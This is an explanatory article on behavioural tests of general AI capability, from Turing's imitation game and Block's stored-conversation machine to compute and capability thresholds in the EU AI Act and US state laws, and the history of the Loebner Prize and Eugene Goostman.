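# Behavioural tests of general AI capability and their use as legal thresholds

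## What a behavioural test of general capability is

A behavioural test assesses an AI system by its outputs and actions, not by its internal workings or how its developer built it. The test measures general capability, rather than skill at one task, if it covers many unrelated kinds of work, such as arithmetic, drafting a letter and planning a journey. The oldest example is the Turing test, in which a human judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

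Such tests began in philosophy as a way to address whether machines could think. Lawyers now have a use for them too, because some legislators and companies want certain duties to begin only when an AI system becomes capable enough. Such a condition is a legal trigger, meaning that a duty, restriction or liability takes effect once a system meets it.

### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if ordinary usage fixed those definitions, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. Within a paragraph, he replaced the question with one based on a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must work out which is which. The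 man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and this contest between a machine and a person is what people now usually mean by the Turing test.

Turing chose typed text so that looks and voice could not count. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Text also makes it easy to cover many subjects, and the test is general in the sense that the interrogator can raise any of them. Turing thought that question and answer could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and in his specimen questions the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

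Turing looked only at the answers because he wanted to admit machines whose builders had developed them largely by experiment and could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. That fairly describes today's large neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

His other reason was that we have no better test for people. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who demands proof of inner experience can be sure only of their own mind, and that we normally rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners already judge by behaviour in the viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined a viva for a machine that had written a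 sonnet. The examiner asks why the line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and asks whether Mr Pickwick would mind the comparison. A candidate who had merely memorised the poem would soon run out of replies.

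Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that the machine fails the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. A pass is therefore evidence of ability, but a failure shows rather little, so a regulator who treats failure as proof of weakness infers more from the test than Turing did.

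### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the claim that good enough behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. He first made the claim as strong as he could, removing the fallible human judge and defining intelligence, for the sake of argument, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

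Block imagined a test that lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many of them in that time, so the set of possible typed conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and loads the list into a machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks up the conversations that begin A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Every reply makes sense because a person thought of it beforehand, but Block wrote that the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that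 produces it.

No one is going to build this machine, and Block himself calculated why. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test uses about 100 of them, the list needs (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main answer to this objection was that a claim about the concept of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Not all philosophers have accepted the example. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, places the machine's defect in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

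Most legal purposes don't require resolving the dispute, because a capability trigger depends on what a system can do. If someone did build the machine, and its stored conversations included sound medical advice, working computer code and persuasive fraud, the advice would help and the fraud would harm just as much as if the machine had understood every word. A statute that restricts systems able to do these things would have no reason to exempt this one. Block's argument would matter more for a law that depended on whether a system has a mind, such as one granting it rights.

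Two parts of the argument do apply to real systems. The first is the worry about stored answers, though on a much smaller scale. No developer can store every conversation, but a system's training data can easily contain a particular test's questions, or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Such a system may pass without the ability the questions were meant to sample. Unlike Block's machine, it will do badly on new questions, so an examiner can detect this from its behaviour alone.

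Block distinguished between the disposition to act intelligently and the capacity to do so. He pointed out that a machine might be intelligent yet not disposed to act intelligently, because its makers had programmed it to believe that doing so was against its interest. A test records what a system did on the day, but a legal rule is usually meant to address what the system could do on another day, with other instructions or other reasons to act. A drafter who writes "performs" when they mean "can perform" therefore changes who the rule covers.

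### What is under test, and how

"An AI" can mean either a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture needed to run them. Under this proposal, the interface, the company's standing instructions to the model and any database the model looks things up in belong to the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system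 only with further components, such as a user interface.

If that is right, nobody can give a behavioural test to a bare model, since it has no way to receive the questions. Every score is for a particular configuration of model, instructions and tools. The configuration can greatly affect the score. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that the same models did better when they were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. A company that adds a tool after the test may therefore make the system more capable without changing any of the model's parameters.

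The configuration can also affect who is held responsible for the result. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that the application's own components had elicited the output.

Tests also differ in how much they cover. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a system can help with one specified harm, such as making a biological weapon. In one design, the uplift study, some people attempt a task with the AI system and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. The difference between their results measures what the system adds. The result is directly relevant to a decision about that harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards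 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A test of general capability is not designed around a particular harm. It appeals to legislators because it may catch systems whose dangerous uses nobody listed in advance, but its score is less closely linked to any single danger than the score on a test for a specific harm. Neither kind of test can replace the other. A specialised biology model could be dangerous but unable to hold a conversation, and a system that does well across office work may be poor at virology. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image. An overall score can hide both these strengths and these weaknesses.

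The format of the test is a separate choice. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system faces the same tasks and anyone with access can repeat the run, which suits a regulator who has to treat companies alike. However, Jones and Bergen point to concerns that high scores on static benchmarks reflect memorisation or shortcuts, whereas a live interrogator can pursue a weakness as soon as one appears.

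Live examination has its own weakness, the examiner's judgement. Block thought that judges could reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed machine-like, or be fooled by a simple trick. His example of such a trick was a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

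### The three parts of a legal trigger

A legal trigger built on any test has three parts: a measured quantity, a threshold on that quantity, and a consequence for crossing the threshold. In drink-driving law, the quantity is the concentration of alcohol in the driver's blood, the threshold in most US states is 0.08 per cent, and the consequence is criminal liability. A legislature can change one part without changing the others, for instance by lowering the threshold or adding a licence suspension to the fine.

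AI companies already write rules in this form. According to Bengio and colleagues, the safety frameworks that twelve of them published or updated in 2025 typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company says it will take a stated measure if a system reaches a stated threshold. Legislation can be vaguer. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act places duties on providers of such models, but the definition doesn't specify how much generality is "significant" or how many tasks make a "wide range", so the provider of a borderline model cannot tell from this wording alone whether the model qualifies.

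Any legal threshold produces two kinds of error. A false trigger applies the rule to a case that should be outside it, and a missed trigger leaves out a case that should be inside. Suppose the purpose of the alcohol limit is to keep impaired drivers off the road. A driver who is over the limit at 0.09 per cent but would have got home safely is a false trigger, and a tired novice who is under it at 0.06 but dangerously impaired is a missed trigger. Both errors occur even when the meter is accurate, because alcohol level does not match impairment exactly. An inaccurate meter adds further errors, by reading 0.09 for a driver who is really at 0.05, or the reverse.

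Lowering the limit catches more dangerous drivers but also more safe ones, and raising it catches fewer of both. To reduce both errors at once, the legislature needs a better meter or needs to measure something more closely tied to the harm.

A false trigger imposes duties meant for the most powerful AI systems on a modest one, and its developer may withdraw a useful product rather than comply. A missed trigger leaves a powerful system without the safeguards that the law intended. Both errors are harder to avoid than in drink-driving tests, because general capability, unlike blood alcohol, is not a physical quantity with an agreed unit, and developers can prepare a system for its test in a way that drivers cannot.

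### Why "AGI" is not enough

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but people who use the term do not agree on its meaning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all, is hotly debated". A law that skipped the test and started its duties when a system becomes AGI would be shorter, but it would rely on this disputed term.

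Part of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence exists. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists have inferred from this that a single factor underlies their performance. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disputes that inference in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in the same article, saying that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

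Even people who accept the idea of AGI disagree widely about where the threshold lies. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the original ChatGPT of November 2022 was already general in a meaningful way, although it fell below human level in most respects. Two parties could sign a contract with a condition that refers to AGI, one believing that the condition is decades from being met and the other that a product already on sale has met it. *A Definition of AGI*, among other attempts to define the term more precisely, proposes a measurable version, but a court has no reason to prefer that measure unless the contract names it.

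So the drafter has to state the test's tasks, conditions and pass mark, meaning the score at which a system counts as over the line. Sun and colleagues give criteria for a workable legal definition. A decision-maker without technical training should be able to apply it from the text, its elements should be things that people can observe or document, and it should describe what a system does rather than how, so that it still applies when the technology changes. They cite Turing's game as an example of an operational definition, one that identifies a thing by the procedure for observing it. A drafter who specifies a test does what Turing did, replacing a question that nobody can settle with one that people can answer.

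Block identified the problem with defining a property as passing a test for it. Under that definition the test can never be wrong, and it becomes absurd to ask whether a system that passed really has the property. A statute written that way would have no false or missed triggers on paper, but both kinds of error would still harm developers and the public. The statute therefore needs to state the threshold's purpose as well as how to measure it, so that a court or regulator can judge the test against that purpose.

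## Deciding whether to trigger on capability, computing power or company size

Before setting a threshold, a drafter has to choose the quantity it applies to. One option is a score on a behavioural test. Most existing laws on advanced AI instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators have also used company revenue and a model's number of users.

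*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount. One that fears misuse of a particular ability can test for that ability, and one that fears disruption from mass adoption can count users. The legislature then needs to ask when the quantity it chooses becomes known, how hard it is to measure, whether outsiders can check it, how closely it tracks the risk, and how easily a company could stay under the threshold without making its model any less dangerous.

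### How the candidates compare

| Quantity | Known before training? | Cheap to measure? | Checkable by outsiders? | Hard to evade? | Close to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Partly, from chip and billing records | Partly | Loosely |
| Capability score | No | Benchmarks yes, expert probing no | Yes, with access to the system | Partly | Closest |
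| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Mostly | Barely |
| Number of users | No | Not for models anyone can download | Rarely | Partly | Only for harms that grow with use |

Compute's clearest advantage is timing. Developers already have to work out how much compute a training run will need, so they can tell before it starts whether the law will apply. Capabilities often become known only after training, and sometimes only after release. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers that too late if the finished model can do serious harm or if someone can steal it. User numbers are known even later, once the model is on sale, so a regulator can hardly use them to decide which companies must follow rules on handling training data.

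Compute is also fairly easy to calculate. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI, compare it to the distance a car has travelled, with the chips' operations per second as the speed. Suppose 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds). The total is 10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The industry has no agreed standard for this calculation, so a drafter still has to state which computations count.

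Unlike computing power and company size, capability has no standard unit. Two evaluators can pick different benchmarks for the same ability, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect the score. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one.

Researchers disagree about whether capability or computing power is easier for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues point out that others can repeat an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the machines a developer uses. Pistillo and colleagues think evaluations are much harder to verify, because methods vary and the thorough ones need deep access to the model. They seem to have different tests in mind. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but few people can repeat weeks of expert probing, and nobody outside the company can test a model it does not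 share.

Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing, but regulators have made little use of these records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and US compute rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule can have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, citing an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

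Koessler and colleagues argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a more distant one. Revenue is more distant still. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-size thresholds because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue does, however, indicate whether a company can afford to comply.

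A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that depend on how widely a model is used. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It gives bias as a risk that matters when a model is widely used, whether or not the model is at the technological frontier. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users could do this kind of harm, and a capability test would miss it.

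### The laws as they stand

The EU and three US states have enacted laws on the most capable general-purpose models. All four use training compute but give it different legal effects.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can decide on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, considering criteria listed in Annex XIII. These include parameter count, dataset size, training cost, training time, energy used in training, benchmark results, and reach, for which 10,000 registered business users is one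 marker.

The Act supports the first of these by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The count is cumulative, and according to Pistillo and colleagues it includes the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by demonstrating that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. The legal question is therefore about capability, and the compute figure determines who has the burden of proof, which falls on the developer above the threshold and on the Commission below it.

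ESM3, a model for designing proteins, shows how the second case could arise. Its developer used about 10^24 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because it is a state-of-the-art model in its field.

Lawyers can also argue about whether high capability is enough to classify a model under Article 51. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the model must also present "systemic risk" as Article 3(65) separately defines it. The wording of Article 51 suggests otherwise, because meeting either of its conditions suffices. If the paper is right, a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable in the world and still contest the classification.

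The American statutes are simpler. California's SB 53, according to Maldonado, applies the term "frontier model" to any foundation model whose training took over 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build applications. The law's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold, but it also required the compute to have cost at least $100 million and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 also matches that language, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives that would add a federal definition.

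New York's amendments widened the definition by removing the cost floor, because computing gets cheaper and a run of 10^26 operations may one day cost less than $100 million. They also narrowed the definition by removing distilled models.

Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about twice the EU threshold and about a fifth of the American one.

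The EU and the states also combine their conditions differently. In the EU, meeting any one condition is enough. This reduces missed triggers, because a model below the compute threshold may still qualify through a Commission decision. California's strictest rules require both high compute and high revenue. This reduces false triggers, but a company with $100 million in revenue could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and still be exempt from those rules.

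### The case against compute

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Maldonado notes that no model on the market exceeded it when Biden set it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP has already grown in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues count two in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote.

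Epoch AI's numbers count against a fixed threshold only if its purpose is to pick out the leading models. Maldonado treats the growth in the number of covered models as a defect, because legislators meant to cover a handful of systems. But suppose they were worried about an ability that first appears at around 10^26 FLOP, such as competent help with a biological weapon. The two-hundredth model with that ability would be about as dangerous as the first, so a law that covered all 200 would be working as intended.

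Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less reliable for either purpose. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, so models as capable as those the threshold once covered can fall below it. Improvements made after the main training run have a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that these can raise performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper figure is three times the American threshold.

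In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. This can pass on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the small model's training run may be far below any statutory threshold. Maldonado lists other ways to make a cheaper model from an existing one, including pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely. A company could also build several models that each fall below the threshold and combine their outputs.

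Training compute also leaves out the computation that a model uses to answer. Many current models work through a problem at length before replying, or produce several attempts and choose among them, and they do better with more computation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no reference to this computation in the EU, US and UK thresholds. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass but only 10^24 if it uses heavy computation when answering. The numbers are illustrative, not experimental. If they are roughly right for some tasks, though, a developer could train a model at a tenth of the EU threshold and use more computation at the time of answering to obtain an ability that the drafters associated with ten times the threshold.

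*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection. General-purpose models have so many uses that often the only features these uses share are technical ones, such as compute and model size. Regulators use these features because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for the harms. The paper favours regulating applications and their effects instead. Its argument also applies to a general capability score, since a high score doesn't show whether a company will use the model to screen job applicants or to write children's stories. The argument is weaker for dangers that exist before anyone chooses an application, such as the theft of a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

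### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Pistillo and colleagues call compute an imprecise indicator of risk and conclude that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical but reach a similar conclusion. They argue that legislators should not use compute alone, and that compute, if used at all, may work best as an initial screen that is easy to apply.

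The case for a compute threshold depends on what happens to a model that exceeds it. Compute is accurate enough to trigger an evaluation, because a regulator needs only an early, rough indication of which models deserve attention. A false trigger then costs the developer the price of that evaluation, which is far less than the cost of meeting the full set of duties.

This is a better defence of the EU's law than of the American ones. Under the EU's law, a developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a frontier model that depends only on whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs.

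In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also favour a modest role for compute. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time, which efficiency gains make steadily harder. They acknowledge that compute has become less closely linked to capability as developers rely more on synthetic data and on computation used when a model answers. Epoch AI projects that even a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover more than 20 models by 2027, although newer models would have overtaken some of them.

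### A capability criterion for the EU

Applying the EU definition of high-impact capabilities requires a way to measure them, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for benchmarks and indicators to supplement the compute threshold. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six studies by outside experts, which do not represent its official position. One of them, by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), combines scores from several cognitive domains into a single measure of generality, which could help interpret "significant generality", a phrase the Act does not define. Another deals directly with the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64).

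In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmark scores into one number. They take the scores of more than 30 models and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. They interpret this combination as general capability. Their worked example uses four benchmarks, with each score expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 5.25.

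The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects; 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions; 2.30 for MATH-level-5, a set of difficult mathematics problems; and 1.98 for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The threshold is the combined score of a reference model that the regulator regards as borderline. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model that scores 0.75, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 on the four benchmarks, in that order, has a combined score of 1.50 and exceeds the threshold.

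Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps, so that weak models need not go through every test. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is not tested further. The next step requires 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. Only a model that passes both steps takes the remaining tests, including more expensive ones in which it works as a software engineer. The cut-offs are illustrative, and a model that meets them can still fall well below the threshold. For example, a model with scores of 0.66, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.85 would pass the first two steps but have a final score of 0.58.

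The method shows that a regulator could apply a capability criterion with a modest amount of money and staff time. The paper suggests treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The criterion would need frequent updates, however. The paper recommends revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and notes that even in 2025 HumanEval might no longer have separated the leading models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now far behind the leaders, so a regulator who adopted the method today would need a newer reference model and harder tests. The formula's result also depends on which models and benchmarks are included, and it measures general capability, not danger.

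### Defining the frontier by comparison

If the reference model changes as the field advances, a model is covered because of how it compares with others rather than because it reaches a fixed level. Article 3(64) already works this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

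These definitions keep up with efficiency gains because they don't depend on how a developer achieved the performance. Their weakness is that the scope of the law depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the best model of a year ago scored 60 on an agreed set of tests, so that any model scoring above 60 now counts as frontier. If the leader scores 90 after a fast year, the law also covers a model at 62, which is far behind the leader. Hardly any model would qualify after a slow year in which the leader reached only 61. Brundage and colleagues accept that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that rapid progress would bring in many.

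The two definitions cover different models when progress slows. If the leading companies stall while others catch up, many models may score 60. All of them would be "no more than a year behind", but none would outperform last year's best, so the first definition would cover them and the second would not. If progress stopped altogether, the Forum's definition would eventually cover no new models, although they would be as capable as the ones it used to cover.

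The EU definition has no 12-month margin, which causes a problem if one developer releases a model far ahead of all others. Its rivals' models would no longer match the most advanced one, so their providers could argue that these models no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though the models have not changed. The Commission could answer that the Act refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, and that this group includes the runners-up. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authorities and accept that some models will drop out of the category whenever the threshold rises.

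A relative definition works poorly for a specific danger, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Protection against a known danger calls for a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is also more predictable, because a developer can't know during training what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes. A relative definition suits duties that exist because nobody yet understands the newest systems, such as outside audits, since understanding tends to improve as a model ages.

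### Compute selects, capability decides

A law can use compute and capability thresholds in sequence because their strengths complement each other. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to have it tested, and the result would determine whether the heavier duties apply. Pistillo and colleagues suggest this arrangement, and Koessler and colleagues also treat the two kinds of threshold as having different functions.

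A made-up example shows how adding a capability test to a compute threshold can change the number of errors. Suppose developers train 200 general-purpose models in a year, and 12 of them belong under the strict rules. A compute threshold selects 50 models, including 11 of the 12. Applying the strict rules to all 50 would produce 39 false triggers and 1 missed trigger. Now suppose all 50 take a capability test, which correctly identifies 10 of the 11 and wrongly flags 2 of the other 39. If the strict rules applied only to the models the test flagged, false triggers would fall to 2 and missed triggers would rise to 2.

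The second stage can therefore remove most of the false triggers, but it cannot catch a model that the first stage missed. This is a reason to set the compute threshold lower than if crossing it triggered the full duties. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety margin below the level of concern, because models can improve after training. They also suggest a lower threshold for some duties on models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall them. A law also needs a way to cover capable models that used little compute. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating a model, and it could use that power for a case like ESM3.

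Some duties can't wait for the capability test. To prevent theft, for example, a developer needs to secure a model during training, before there is anything to test. The compute threshold can trigger early duties, such as notifying the regulator and protecting the model, while the capability result governs later ones. The law must also state what happens if the result is unclear, as it often will be, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Under the EU presumption, a model above the compute threshold stays in the category unless its provider shows that it doesn't belong there. Drafters must decide separately who runs the test and when.

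The compute threshold will still need to change. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, in response to changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. SB 53, according to Maldonado, requires only an annual reassessment. Some researchers have proposed building the adjustment into the unit. "Effective compute" would express the size of a training run as the number of operations it would have needed at a base year's efficiency, such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate it, and that any method would first require choosing a measure of performance.

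*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compute limit that could halt dangerous training runs, with capability tests used to adjust it. The paper rejects capability tests as the trigger because tests for known dangers cannot rule out unknown ones, but it argues that a broad set of tests could show when the limit is out of date. If developers once needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score and one of them now reaches it with 2 × 10^25, the regulator would lower the limit to match. The paper proposes adding a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and it leaves open which tests to use.

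Their proposal would lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it stays at a constant level of capability. A threshold meant to cover only the top 10 or 20 models would instead have to rise as training runs grow, and Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. A law that lets a regulator amend the threshold therefore has to specify which aim to follow. Otherwise the regulator could use the same evidence of progress to justify raising or lowering it.

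## How the Turing test's rules were set, met and disputed

The Turing test has had published pass marks for longer than any other test of AI, so anyone drafting a capability threshold can learn the most from its history. Turing gave a figure in 1950, others later proposed stricter ones, and chatbots have met several of them. Each time, critics disputed whether the result counted. Many of the disputes were about points the original rules left open, such as who should judge and what sort of person the machine may pretend to be.

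### Turing's forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of some 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. Later accounts, such as Agrawal's *Guilty until proven human*, often restate this as a prediction that the machine would fool 30 per cent of interrogators.

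This is a low bar, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the figure was also only a forecast about machines around the year 2000. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man and a woman play, but he never measured how often that is. If interrogators picked out the woman in 60 per cent of games, a machine that they picked out in 70 per cent would fail.

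In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing described another version of the test, in which a machine has to fool a considerable proportion of a jury whose members are not experts on machines. Asked when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, he said it would take at least 100 years, a very different estimate from the one he had given for the first version in 1950.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, list other things that Turing's 1950 paper left open: whether the judges should be laypeople or experts, how much the players should know about one another, and what anyone gains by doing well. Whoever ran a test had to decide these points.

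### The Loebner Prize

From 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest, the first regular running of the test, in which judges typed messages to programs and to people and tried to tell them apart. The program the judges found most humanlike won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it had fooled nobody. No program won the two larger prizes, which were $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in text and $100,000 for one that could also handle pictures and sound.

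At the first contest the organisers limited each conversation to a single topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made many nonsensical replies acceptable. Some judges mistook a woman answering questions on Shakespeare for a machine because they thought she knew too much to be human. The organisers dropped the topic limits a few years later. In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, one fewer than it needed to pass 30 per cent.

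Loebner died in 2016. Biever (2023), in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*, reports that the contests stopped after 2019 because the money had run out. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the prize ended shortly before chatbots had a serious chance of winning it.

The annual medal went to the best program entered that year, a relative standard like the definitions of "frontier" that shift with the leading models. Programs only had to beat that year's rivals, and for decades they often did so by changing the subject or answering a question with a joke. The way the contest ended offers regulators a more practical lesson. A test with live judges costs money every time it is run, so a law that depends on one needs funding that will outlast the test's first sponsor.

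### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a test at the Royal Society in London with 30 judges and five programs. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a program and a person at the same time. Ten judges, or 33 per cent, took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for the human. The university used 30 per cent as the pass mark and announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

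Eugene Goostman's developers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age could claim to know anything but would not be expected to know everything. Judges could attribute garbled or ignorant replies to the boy's age or his English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered something between two and four, perhaps three.

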